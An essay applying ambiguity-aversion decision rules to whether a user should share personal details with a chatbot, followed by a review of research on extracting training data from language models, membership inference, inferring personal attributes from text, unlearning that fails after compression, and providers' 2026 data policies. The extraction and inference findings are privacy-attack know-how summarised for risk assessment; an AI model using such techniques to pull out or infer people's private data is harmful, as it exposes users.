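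Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to people he met professionally, including several prominent economists, and acknowledged that this was not a controlled experiment. He gave them time to reconsider, which makes their answers more interesting than those from a quick survey. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, broke them and stood by their choices after seeing exactly which axiom they had broken. This doesn't settle whether they were right to do so, but their choices are hard to attribute to carelessness.

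In Ellsberg's variations, people who drew a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn, and found the colours evenly split, became only a little less reluctant to bet on it. Many still chose the known urn when it held 49 balls of the winning colour and 51 of the other, accepting slightly worse odds in order to know what they were. A chatbot user with the same preference might choose a provider with an audited misuse rate of 2.1% over one that publishes no rate, even if her best guess for the second is 2%.

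Ellsberg mentions a solution to the two-urn problem in connection with experiments by Howard Raiffa. A bettor who flips a coin to choose a colour has exactly a one-half chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains. This works because a bet on black is likely to win in just those cases where a bet on red is likely to lose. The driver can't protect herself this way, because she holds nothing that would benefit her if her provider misbehaved.

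### One letter, several rules

Take a smaller decision than the one about her eyes. The driver wants a chatbot to write to her bank, asking to postpone a loan payment because of her symptoms and the shifts she has missed. It would save her an evening's work, which she values at $20. If the details got back to her employer, she would lose about $400 in overtime. Her break-even probability, the chance of harm at which the expected loss equals the benefit, is

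20 ÷ 400 = 5%.

If she knew the chance was 2%, the net value would be 20 − 0.02 × 400 = +$12, and she should go ahead. But suppose she knows only that the chance is between 0.5% and 10%. At the low end the letter is worth 20 − 2 = +$18, and at the high end 20 − 40 = −$20. The break-even probability is inside the range, so she can't tell from her evidence whether the true chance is above or below it.

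Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give one answer. She should judge each action by its lowest expected value over all the probabilities she considers possible, and then pick the action whose lowest value is highest:

V(a) = min EU(a, p), with p ranging over a set C.

Disclosing scores −$20 and refusing scores zero, so she writes the letter herself.

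Maxmin users assume the worst credible probability of harm, not the worst outcome. If the driver compared only worst outcomes, she would weigh a loss of $380 (the $400 less the value of the evening saved) against zero, and would refuse even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. Under maxmin, she would accept if that were the highest credible chance.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, much as Savage had done. They weakened the condition that plays the role of the sure-thing principle and added uncertainty aversion, which requires that a person who is indifferent between two gambles like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Raiffa's coin flip is an example of such a mixture. They then proved that anyone who meets their conditions behaves as if she had a set of probabilities and judged each action by its lowest expected utility across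 that set. The set is subjective, and the theorem does not determine whether the driver's set should include 10%.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist working on the same problem in the early 1950s, proposed giving some weight to the good end of the range as well:

V(a) = w × (worst expected value) + (1 − w) × (best expected value)

With w = 1, this rule is the same as maxmin. The value of sending the letter to the chatbot is −20w + 18(1 − w) = 18 − 38w, which is positive only if w is below about 0.47, so a mild optimist would send it and a mild pessimist would not. Because the formula doesn't specify how to choose w, it is more useful for describing people's temperaments than for advising them.

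Ellsberg preferred to combine the worst case with the person's best estimate, using a number ρ between 0 and 1 for her confidence in that estimate:

V(a) = ρ × (value at best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst expected value)

If 2% is the driver's best guess, this gives 12ρ − 20(1 − ρ) = 32ρ − 20, and she should disclose if ρ is above 0.625. Here, at least, the weight is related to evidence, since a good inspection report should raise ρ and might also narrow the range.

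The remaining rule comes from Savage, and is a rival to his own theory. Minimax regret tells her to think about how much worse she would have done than if she had known p all along:

R(a, p) = (value of the best available action at p) − EU(a, p)

She then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. If she discloses and the chance of harm was 10%, she regrets losing $20. If she refuses and the chance was 0.5%, she regrets the $18 she passed up. She therefore refuses, by a margin of $2. In a straight choice between disclosing and refusing, minimax regret gives the same answer as the weighted rule with w set to one half, which explains the close result.

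If the letter is urgent, so that the help is worth $50, the net value ranges from +$10 to +$48, and she should accept the help under any of these rules. She should also accept under any of them if she leaves out her name, her employer and her exact symptoms. The chatbot then writes a slightly worse letter, worth $15, but a leak would cost her only $100, so the net value is between +$5 and +$14.50.

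| Rule | Full prompt, benefit $20 | Full prompt, benefit $50 | Redacted prompt, benefit $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chance of 2% | +12: disclose | +42: disclose | +13: disclose |
| Maxmin | −20: refuse | +10: disclose | +5: disclose |
| Weighted best and worst | 18 − 38w: disclose if w < 0.47 | 48 − 38w: disclose | 14.5 − 9.5w: disclose |
| Ellsberg's rule, best guess 2% | 32ρ − 20: disclose if ρ > 0.625 | 10 + 32ρ: disclose | 5 + 8ρ: disclose |
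| Minimax regret | 20 against 18: refuse | 0 against 48: disclose | 0 against 14.5: disclose |

Each column compares one prompt with sending nothing. In practice the driver could choose among all three options, and the choice of rule matters much less once she considers leaving her name out. Redaction beats the $20 version under maxmin, since its +5 is better than zero for refusing and −20 for typing everything. Its largest regret is $3.50, compared with $18 for refusing and $25 for typing everything. It also wins at a known 2% chance of harm, by $13 to $12. She should type everything only if she is confident that the chance of harm is below about 1.7%, or if she follows the weighted rule with w below about 0.12.

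Choosing by regret has a known defect: adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. This happens with the same numbers if the full letter is worth $22. If she can only type everything or refuse, her largest regret is $18 for typing and $20 for refusing, so typing is better. When she notices that she could redact, the largest regret from typing everything rises to $23, while the figure for refusing stays at $20. Refusing now ranks above typing everything, although neither option has changed. Ellsberg points out that people who choose by regret break Savage's first condition, which requires consistent ranking, and he had this kind of reversal in mind.

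### Is a guess good enough?

A Bayesian would say that the driver gave up too early. She knows roughly how often big companies lose data, what this one would gain by breaking its promise, and what would happen to it if a regulator found out. Ellsberg himself allows that someone facing an urn with unknown contents can ask whether the experimenter has rigged it, and how. The driver can combine this evidence into one probability, however rough, and use that.

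On this view, an uncertain probability needs no special treatment. She can average the possibilities into one figure, as she did after reading about the health-screening product, and for a single decision she should treat that figure like a known chance. Verification is still valuable, because it would make her estimate more accurate and save her from some bad choices, but she can choose rationally without it. Giving extra weight to the worst case looks like double-counting, because her estimate already includes the bad possibilities, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

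Another Bayesian argument, from Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The ambiguity aversion literature*, is that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as caring about irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information.

The three-colour urn shows how a person could come to avoid free information. Suppose she prefers bet IV to bet III, and someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow before she finally chooses. If it is yellow, both bets pay $100. If it isn't, only red and black are left, and a maxmin user who updates each of her probabilities in the usual way will now prefer red, which means switching to III. She can see in advance that, if she listens, she will end up with III whenever the choice matters. At the moment she likes III less, so she puts her fingers in her ears. (A defender of maxmin can reply that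 she should make a plan and stick to it, but then she has to carry out a choice that she no longer likes.)

The letter example gives a similar result. Suppose the driver could pay for an audit that revealed the true chance of harm before she typed anything. Under strict maxmin, she should pay nothing, because if the auditor found the worst case, 10%, she would refuse anyway and lose the fee. A Bayesian who spreads her belief evenly over the range from 0.5% to 10% would pay up to about $4.26. Under minimax regret, the driver should be willing to pay almost $18, because the fee would then be the only thing she could regret. It counts against maxmin that a rule designed for people who lack information can imply that information is worth nothing to them.

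The best reply to the Bayesians is that choosing a probability without any basis for it doesn't make someone more rational. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a talk entitled "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never heard either word could say there is a 72.3% probability that all cydophines are abordites without contradicting herself, but it would be strange to call that more rational than saying she has no idea. Their more serious example is a public health official deciding whether to give babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. They do not think she should defend her decision to bereaved parents with a probability she picked because the theory required one.

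An even split is no more neutral. If the driver spreads her belief evenly between 0.5% and 10%, her average is 5.25%, the letter is worth −$1 and she refuses to disclose. Her colleague spreads his belief evenly across doublings, so he considers a chance between 0.5% and 1% as likely as one between 5% and 10%. His average is about 3.2%, the letter is worth about +$7 and he discloses. They have the same evidence and stakes, and differ only in their choice of scale, which neither could justify.

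Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that maxmin is perfectly rational either. They want both the consistency that Savage's axioms require and beliefs based on evidence, but sometimes a person cannot have both. She can then follow a default, such as standard medical practice, or plan for the worst case, and they admit that each option has faults. Their opponents Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

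A Bayesian can fairly reply that the range is a guess too. Had the driver said "0.5% to 4%" instead of "0.5% to 10%", disclosing would have been the maxmin choice, and she can't prove that 10% is a better upper end than 4%. But she doesn't need an exact upper end. She only needs to ask whether her evidence rules out chances above 5%, and people can often answer that question even when they couldn't defend an exact number. If the evidence does rule them out, the guess does no harm. If it doesn't, she would be relying on a number she has no evidence for, and Gilboa and colleagues seem right that such a number shouldn't settle the matter, though it could still break a tie when the stakes are small.

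### When every rule agrees

The $50 letter was easy because its value stayed positive even at 10%. Write p_max for the highest probability of harm that the evidence leaves credible. Disclosing beats not disclosing under every one of these rules if

B > p_max × L

If the benefit B exceeds the expected loss at the highest credible probability of harm, disclosure is rational under every rule, whatever prior a Bayesian holds within the credible range and whatever the weight w. A user who can't verify anything about a provider's conduct can therefore still disclose rationally, because she needs only an upper bound on the probability. If B is smaller than the expected loss even at the lowest credible probability, refusing is rational under every rule. The rules differ only when the break-even probability falls inside the range.

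If there are several possible harms, she should look for the worst credible total. Adding up the maximum for each harm can overstate this total, because the maxima may not occur together. For instance, a provider that deletes chats quickly may be less exposed to theft but more likely to have sold the data first. If she is also unsure about the benefit, she should use its lowest credible value, which is zero if the bank might ignore her letter.

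This condition is also necessary for a strict maxmin user, but not for a Bayesian, who would often find it too demanding. It doesn't settle whether a third option, such as redaction, would be better still.

### Small risks over a thousand chats

A chance of 0.1% per chat sounds like nothing. Over n independent chats, each with probability p of leading to harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

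which for a thousand chats comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who asks a chatbot three questions a day gets there in eleven months.

The benefits also add up across chats. A thousand chats worth $20 each are worth $20,000, which far outweighs a 63% chance of losing $400. The danger lies in chats that are worth very little. Suppose the driver pastes in whole messages with names and addresses when a summary would do, and this saves her ten cents' worth of effort each time. Over a thousand chats she gains $100 and takes on an expected loss of about $253, if the harm can happen only once. She could have seen the problem by applying the ordinary rule to a single chat, which gained her ten cents at an expected cost of forty. But few people multiply $400 by 0.1%, and many would round the risk down to zero.

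The 63% figure assumes that each chat is exposed independently of the others, which is convenient but often false. A thief who gets into her account takes all thousand chats at once. If that were the only danger, and its total chance were 0.1%, 63% would be far too high. But the loss would be larger, because a thief with all the chats can combine them to work out facts that can't be learned from any single one.

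Knight observed that uncertainty tends to shrink when people group many cases, because the fluctuations partly cancel out. This helps an insurer with a thousand houses much more than a user with a thousand chats. The same hidden practice applies to every chat, so a mistaken belief about the provider will not average out, though random variation between chats may. If the chance of harm per chat is somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1%, the chance of at least one harm over a thousand independent chats is somewhere between about 10% and 63%, and having more chats does not help the user find out where in that range it falls.

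### Harms missing from the list

The worst credible expected loss covers only the harms that someone has listed. Maxmin therefore gives no protection against unlisted harms, however wide its set of probabilities for the listed ones. Knight recognized that some events are so unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment, and the future uses of old chats may well include some. Binmore (2017) worries more generally that axioms in decision theory close people's minds to whatever the formalism leaves out.

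In the worst case, the $50 letter leaves a margin of $10. An unlisted harm with a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $5,000 would use up half of that margin, and one with the same chance of costing $20,000 would use up more than all of it. The driver can't include either figure, since she hasn't thought of the harm. She also can't use an upper bound, because any number she chose could be too small. If she made it large enough to cover everything, she would have to refuse every disclosure to anyone, including her doctor.

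Sending less information is the only precaution here that doesn't require the user to guess the harm correctly. If she leaves her employer's name out of a prompt, nobody can later use that prompt to find her employer, even for a purpose she didn't foresee.

Refusal carries risks too, even when it is the familiar choice. Ellsberg noticed that cautious rules tend to favour whatever a person is already doing, and that her confidence in the status quo may come from ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". A bus driver who tells nobody about her blurred vision avoids every privacy harm, foreseen or not, but she may still crash.

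### Losses that fall on other people

So far the driver has counted only her own losses, but when she or any of her siblings tells a chatbot about their mother's multiple sclerosis, they also reveal something about the others. Suppose there are four siblings, and each can get $20 worth of help by describing the family's medical history. Each faces a worst credible expected loss of $12 from their own disclosure, so each comes out $8 ahead and meets the condition for disclosing. But each disclosure also costs each of the other three $5 in expected harm. If all four disclose, each gains $8 but loses $15 from the others' disclosures, ending up $7 worse off than if nobody had disclosed. No sibling can fix this alone, because one who stops gives up the $8 and still bears the $15.

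Acemoglu and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, analyse a market with this structure, in which a platform learns about some users from data that others share. They find that sharing by some people leads others to share more. As other people, such as her siblings, reveal more about the driver, she expects less extra harm from sharing her own data and will accept less money for it. The price of data falls and people share too much. In their model, competition between platforms does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off if the data market shut down.

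An auditor who told all four siblings the exact probability of every harm would not help them either, because each would still be $8 better off disclosing.

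## What tests of language models show about data risk

To use the condition B > p_max × L, a user needs an upper limit on the chance of harm and some idea of the size of the loss. Researchers have tested language models for privacy leaks for years, and their results seem an obvious source for both numbers.

Take the driver's late-night chat and one route to harm, in which the provider trains a model on the chat and a stranger later gets the model to repeat it. The probability of harm by this route is a product:

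p = u × m × e × h

u is the chance that the provider trains on the chat, m is the chance that the trained model retains a recognizable piece of it, e is the chance that someone's prompt makes the model output that piece, and h is the chance that whoever reads it connects it with her and harms her. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

Extraction tests, which are attempts to get a model to repeat its training text, measure m and e together. Membership inference is an attempt to work out from the finished model whether a particular text was in the training data, and machine unlearning is an attempt to return m to zero. In attribute inference, a reader works out facts about a person from text the reader already has. This requires no training on the chat, so it mostly affects L, the size of the loss.

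### Text that models repeat

Researchers measure text in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Fifty tokens is roughly forty words of English, long enough that an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known extraction result. The researchers spent $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained memorized ones, including a person's email signature. In more ordinary tests of the same model, only 0.02% of its tokens belonged to a copied passage. The 16.9% is a share of outputs, many of them produced by very odd prompts, so it does not measure the chance that any given person's details leaked. The memorized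 details belonged to dozens of people.

That weakness was specific to one model, but commercial models kept repeating training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them and extracted nearly all of a few well-known books. For most of the eleven copyrighted books they tried, they extracted 10% or less of the text.

A model can also match a text exactly by guessing well, as many could when finishing "the patient should consult a". In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared text that a model had trained on with similar text that it couldn't have. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. The model produced the next ten tokens correctly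 for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. Over fifty tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing explains almost none of the matches at that length.

Those tests gave the model the start of the passage, but strangers mostly type other things. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how much the input affects whether a model repeats its training data. They took three open models, collected 10,000 outputs for each kind of input, and searched the full training data for matches.

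| Input | Outputs with a copied run of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is less alarming than it looks because the outputs were mostly code and coding exercises. The models tested were also base models, which lack the later training that turns them into chatbots, and Barmina and colleagues warn against assuming the figures apply to chatbots without testing.

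Almost none of this text came from private conversations. The nearest case is *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026), which tested bots trained on dialogues. When the testers supplied no part of the original dialogue, up to 67% of the single values they extracted, such as names, were genuine, as were up to 26% of the full records of users' requests. Both percentages are shares of the extracted material, not of the training data. Real chats may have leaked this way at least once. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* mentions Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot accused of revealing addresses and bank accounts from the messages used to train it.

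### From an average to one user

It is tempting to take the 0.74% as the driver's risk. But an average of 0.74% could mean that every passage has about that chance of coming out. It could also mean that 99% of passages have a chance of 0.1% and the remaining 1% have a chance of 64%, since

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 64% ≈ 0.74%.

The second pattern is closer to what testers find. Cooper and colleagues examined four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and found evidence that the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%. Even a precise figure would not show whether a model had memorized the driver's passage.

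A model is more likely to memorize text that is repeated in its training data. The long passages in Barmina and colleagues' tests typically occurred several times in the training data, and often dozens of times, whereas the driver typed her symptoms once. That should lower her risk but doesn't eliminate it. When Comma, one of the models they tested, received no input, 6.6% of its outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in its training data. Text from a chat may also be repeated more than it seems. Training examples built from successive turns of a dialogue repeat the earlier turns, which increases memorization. A user who pastes the same paragraph of medical history into every new chat also creates repeated text.

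The 0.74% figure also applies only when someone has typed the fifty tokens before the passage. A stranger who can do that already has a good part of the driver's chat. The greater danger is a prompt that contains her name and brings out her mother's diagnosis, and a test on Wikipedia passages gives very little indication of how often that would work.

Finally, a model can retain text that it is very unlikely to ever output. Cooper and colleagues found sequences that had only about a 10⁻²¹ chance of being produced per attempt, which was still high enough to show memorization. Producing one with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Limiting the number of attempts to 100,000 reduced the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that came out word for word from 68.5% to 12.3%. So m can be fairly large while m × e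 is small.

### What a reader can work out

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. It cost a hundredth as much as human labellers. In one example, a user complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concluded that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make them.

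The 85% is measured against answers that the researchers recorded after reading each profile. They could establish 1,184 attributes, out of 4,160 if every profile had been complete. The models were therefore very good at finding what careful humans could also find, which is less than guessing 85% of everything about a person. The newer *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates of 86.7% and 84.6% on two benchmarks, using a system that also identifies the posts behind each guess. A user could apply the same idea to a prompt to find which sentence to delete before sending it.

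Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the driver's in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They drew 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one language model play each person while another played the chatbot. A separate model then tried to recover the profile from the conversation alone. Although the simulated users were told to treat personal information as private, 33–41% of each profile was recoverable, or about seven to nine of 21 attributes. The model's first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred.

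All but one of the conversations exposed a sensitive mental-health attribute, which is not very surprising in conversations about mental health. I am more concerned that exposure was not concentrated in the longer conversations or among the most distressed users, so keeping a chat short may not help much. The main weakness is that software simulated the users, although overall they disclosed about as much as people do in real counselling transcripts.

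These results weaken the case for redaction. In the letter example, leaving out the driver's name, employer and exact symptoms cut the loss from a leak from $400 to $100. Suppose that anyone who gets hold of the letter has a chance t of working out what she left out. The expected loss from a leak is then 100 + 300t dollars. At the highest credible chance of harm, 10%, the $15 letter is worth sending only if

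10 + 30t < 15,

which means that t must be below one in six. Deleting the employer's name does little if she also mentions the route number and the depot's new canteen. Leaving out her name may not keep her anonymous either. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that publicly available models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people on a large scale, and warns that the probability rises with each small detail a user posts.

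### Looking for a chat in the finished model

If the driver suspects that her provider trained on her chat even though her settings disallowed it, a membership inference test should, in principle, show whether it did. The test relies on models' tendency to assign a higher probability to text they trained on than to similar text they did not.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a strong form of membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They trained over 4,000 comparison models, with and without particular texts, to see what difference each text made. They scored the test by how often it ranked a random training text above a random outside one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Under realistic training conditions, the score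 stayed below 70% for every size of model they tried, up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Many individual verdicts could change with the random order in which a model processed its data.

Half of the texts in that experiment were training texts, so a place in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds that a text came from the training data by 713 ÷ 287, or about 2.5. If the driver starts out believing there is a 2% chance that the provider broke its promise, the same result for her chat should raise that to only about 5%, which is hardly enough to take to a regulator.

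An auditor with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, might do little better. Hayes and colleagues had the model, the training method and the pool of texts, and still got 287 of their 1,000 best guesses wrong. Testing the weights is no substitute for checking the provider's training records, which could show whether a text was used if they are complete and accurate.

Even a positive result is hard to interpret. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that these tests often give positive results for texts that closely resemble a training text, so a positive result for a message about numb fingers could come from a similar post online. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such a test can't serve as proof because nobody can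 establish its false positive rate. Doing so would require retraining the model without the text, which is impractical for a large model. They accept some other evidence, such as text extracted from the model or specially made strings planted in advance.

A test can also miss sensitive content that a model has retained. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased text may keep its sensitive content without matching the original. If a provider trained a model on a summary of the driver's chat, a search for her sentences could find nothing even though the model retained the diagnosis.

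The tests are much more effective on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a smaller set of data, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the field. This suggests that such models carry clearer traces of individual records. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models can reproduce examples from their later training word for word or nearly so. A chat used in later training may therefore be more exposed than one mixed into the trillions of tokens used in initial training.

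### Taking a chat back out

Deleting a chat from a database does not remove its influence on a model that has already trained on it. Retraining the model without the chat would remove that influence, but it is very expensive. Machine unlearning is the cheaper alternative, in which engineers adjust the existing model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted text.

Unlearning often changes a model's weights only slightly, and those changes can be lost when a provider compresses the model to make it cheaper to run. Compression stores each weight with less precision. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.41 and the compressed model stores only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.4. *QUAIL* (2026) found that, with standard methods and compression to four bits (sixteen possible values per weight), more than 99.9% of weights had the same compressed value as before unlearning. In some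 settings, the compressed model recovered over 80% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier result of up to 83% and criticizes the usual practice of testing a model only before compression.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) notes that carefully designed prompts, like compression, can bring out information that remains in a model after it seems to have been erased.

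Better methods exist. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports forgetting that survives compression substantially better. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a score for word-for-word memorization of books was only 0.87 after four-bit compression, practically the same as before. For news articles, that score rose by 4.69 points to 5.79, which is still low, but a separate score for knowledge of the articles' content rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. The knowledge score matters more for the driver, because a model that no longer reproduces her wording could still reveal the diagnosis.

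### What the provider can know

A provider that was asked to estimate the driver's risk could look up u. The next two factors are harder to determine, because failing to extract her sentence does not show that it is gone from the model. Cooper and colleagues say this explicitly, and Barmina and colleagues say that a low score does not show that a given document is safe.

Extraction tests therefore give a lower bound on how much a model has memorized, and more testing can only raise that bound or leave it unchanged. The condition B > p_max × L needs an upper bound, which has to come from another source, such as differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model.

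The chance of extraction also depends on what strangers will type and how often. When Barmina and colleagues used everyday sentences as prompts, under 1% of individual outputs contained a long run of copied text, but 3.3–7.2% of the sentences produced one at least once in ten tries. A popular chatbot receives a great many prompts, which gives such copying many chances to occur. The value of h also depends on people the provider doesn't know about, such as the driver's supervisor.

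A provider could still learn more than outsiders can. It has both the training data and the chatbot's real outputs, so it could search for text that appears in both, much as Barmina and colleagues did, and publish how often users' words reappear. That figure would be useful, but it would again be an average and cover only past prompts, and a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases. Even if a provider honestly says it knows of no case in which its model repeated a user's chat, it may be unable to give the driver a probability.

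### How much memorization matters

The driver may not need that probability, because this route to harm could be very unlikely. Her chat would be a tiny part of an enormous training set. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their test had correctly identified, and had no meaningful chance of getting any of them. Even the easiest, with its first fifty tokens supplied, would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. However, the model was small, and Nasr and colleagues found that larger models repeat more of their training data.

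Providers can also remove duplicates and filter out personal details before training. Removing duplicates should help, since much of the text that models repeat occurs many times in the training data, but the evidence is mixed. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models of two sizes, trained with and without duplicate removal. The models trained without duplicates repeated slightly more training text, at 0.578% of output tokens against 0.453% for the smaller size and 0.596% against 0.548% for the larger. Filtering out names and addresses should reduce h, although Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer many attributes from text that anonymization tools had cleaned.

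Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that privacy research has focused on the wrong risks. Of the 1,322 papers they reviewed, 92% concerned either memorization of training data or cryptographic protection of chats. The rest covered inference, leaks through AI agents and the gathering of scattered public facts. They consider ordinary exposure more pressing, and their examples include more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok that became public through shared links and could be read without extracting anything from a model.

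Some invented numbers show why the comparison matters. Let u be one half, m and e one in a thousand each, and h one in a hundred. The chance of harm through training is then

0.5 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000000005,

or 1 in 200 million. If the chance that a thief steals her stored chats is 1 in 1,000, and h is the same, the chance of harm through theft is 1 in 100,000, which is 2,000 times larger. The estimate of m could be a hundred times too low and theft would still be twenty times more likely to harm her. On numbers like these, she can leave m unknown and spend her effort on what the provider stores and who can read it. A thief would also have the whole conversation in order, and could hand it to a model like the ones that Staab and colleagues tested.

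## What providers disclose, and what changed after users had decided

Users can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can read what it has published about its data practices. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published. All six are US developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and by some estimates they have a combined share of nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

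For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They then opened a new account and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings linked to, for 28 documents in all. They sorted the provisions by hand into categories based mostly on California's consumer privacy law, and another team member checked each person's work.

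All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, though the evidence is weaker for some than for others. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, saying that Amazon may review and keep what users enter to improve its AI models. Their table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". They also took "we may train on your chats" to mean "we do" unless the company ruled it out. That is a sensible reading for a cautious user, but a company that reserves the right to train on chats hasn't disclosed how many it trains on, so u in the product u × m × e × h from the last section could be anything up to one.

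Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI offered users a way to opt out of training, while Amazon and Meta did not specify one. King and colleagues list Google as offering an opt-out in their table, but write in the text that it gave no clear way to opt out.

Storage periods varied more. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some ordinary chats indefinitely. Meta's stated limit, "as long as we need it to provide our Products", set no fixed period. Google deleted ordinary chats after 18 months unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic kept them for 30 days, or five years if the user allowed training. All six providers also appeared to keep certain chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

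The 28 documents left many questions unanswered. The companies gave no details of how they stored chats and memories, or of when they separated chats from users' identities. Amazon, Google and Meta did not say whether they removed identifying details before training. Only Microsoft described removing particular items, such as names and phone numbers, from users' chats. The answers that did exist were scattered. The researchers needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and an ordinary user is unlikely to do the same.

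### Consumer terms in late 2026

Several policies changed while King and colleagues were still reading them. OpenAI still trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to the August 2026 version of *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Microsoft has the same default for its Copilot chatbot in most countries. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last revised in October 2026, training depends on a setting called Keep activity. At Anthropic, it depends on a choice users make when they sign up or in their settings, and the company's *How long do you store my data?* gives the storage periods for each choice.

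| Provider | Trains on consumer chats | Storage | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Deletes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions | On the Free and Go plans |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat | None |
| Google | Yes, while Keep activity is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep activity off; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat | Does not use chats for ads at present |
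| Microsoft | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default | May use chat history to personalize ads, depending on settings |

The opt-outs cover less than a user might expect. OpenAI's applies only to new conversations, and if a user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up under a reply, the whole conversation may be used for training. When a user opts out, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats for future training but does not remove them from models already trained or in training. Microsoft excludes future chats from training its AI models but reserves the right to use them for advertising, security and general product improvement. When Keep activity is off, Google trains on new chats only if it receives them with feedback, but it can still turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

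Opting out of training still leaves the chat on the provider's servers, so it does little for the driver if her main worry is a thief or a court order. Temporary chats help more, since OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days and Google for 72 hours.

OpenAI lists four reasons why authorized staff or contractors may open a user's content, which are to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters and improve models. Opting out removes only the last reason. OpenAI says it logs every access and limits access to people who need it. Microsoft allows no opt-out from human review because, it says, it has to investigate suspected violations of its rules. Google has reviewers read a "subset" of chats but doesn't disclose how large it is. It keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

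Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. This protects someone who asks about pasta more than someone who mentions her name, her depot and her mother's illness. King and colleagues cite Business Insider's interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material. This shows that people can be identified from reviewed chats, but not how often that happens.

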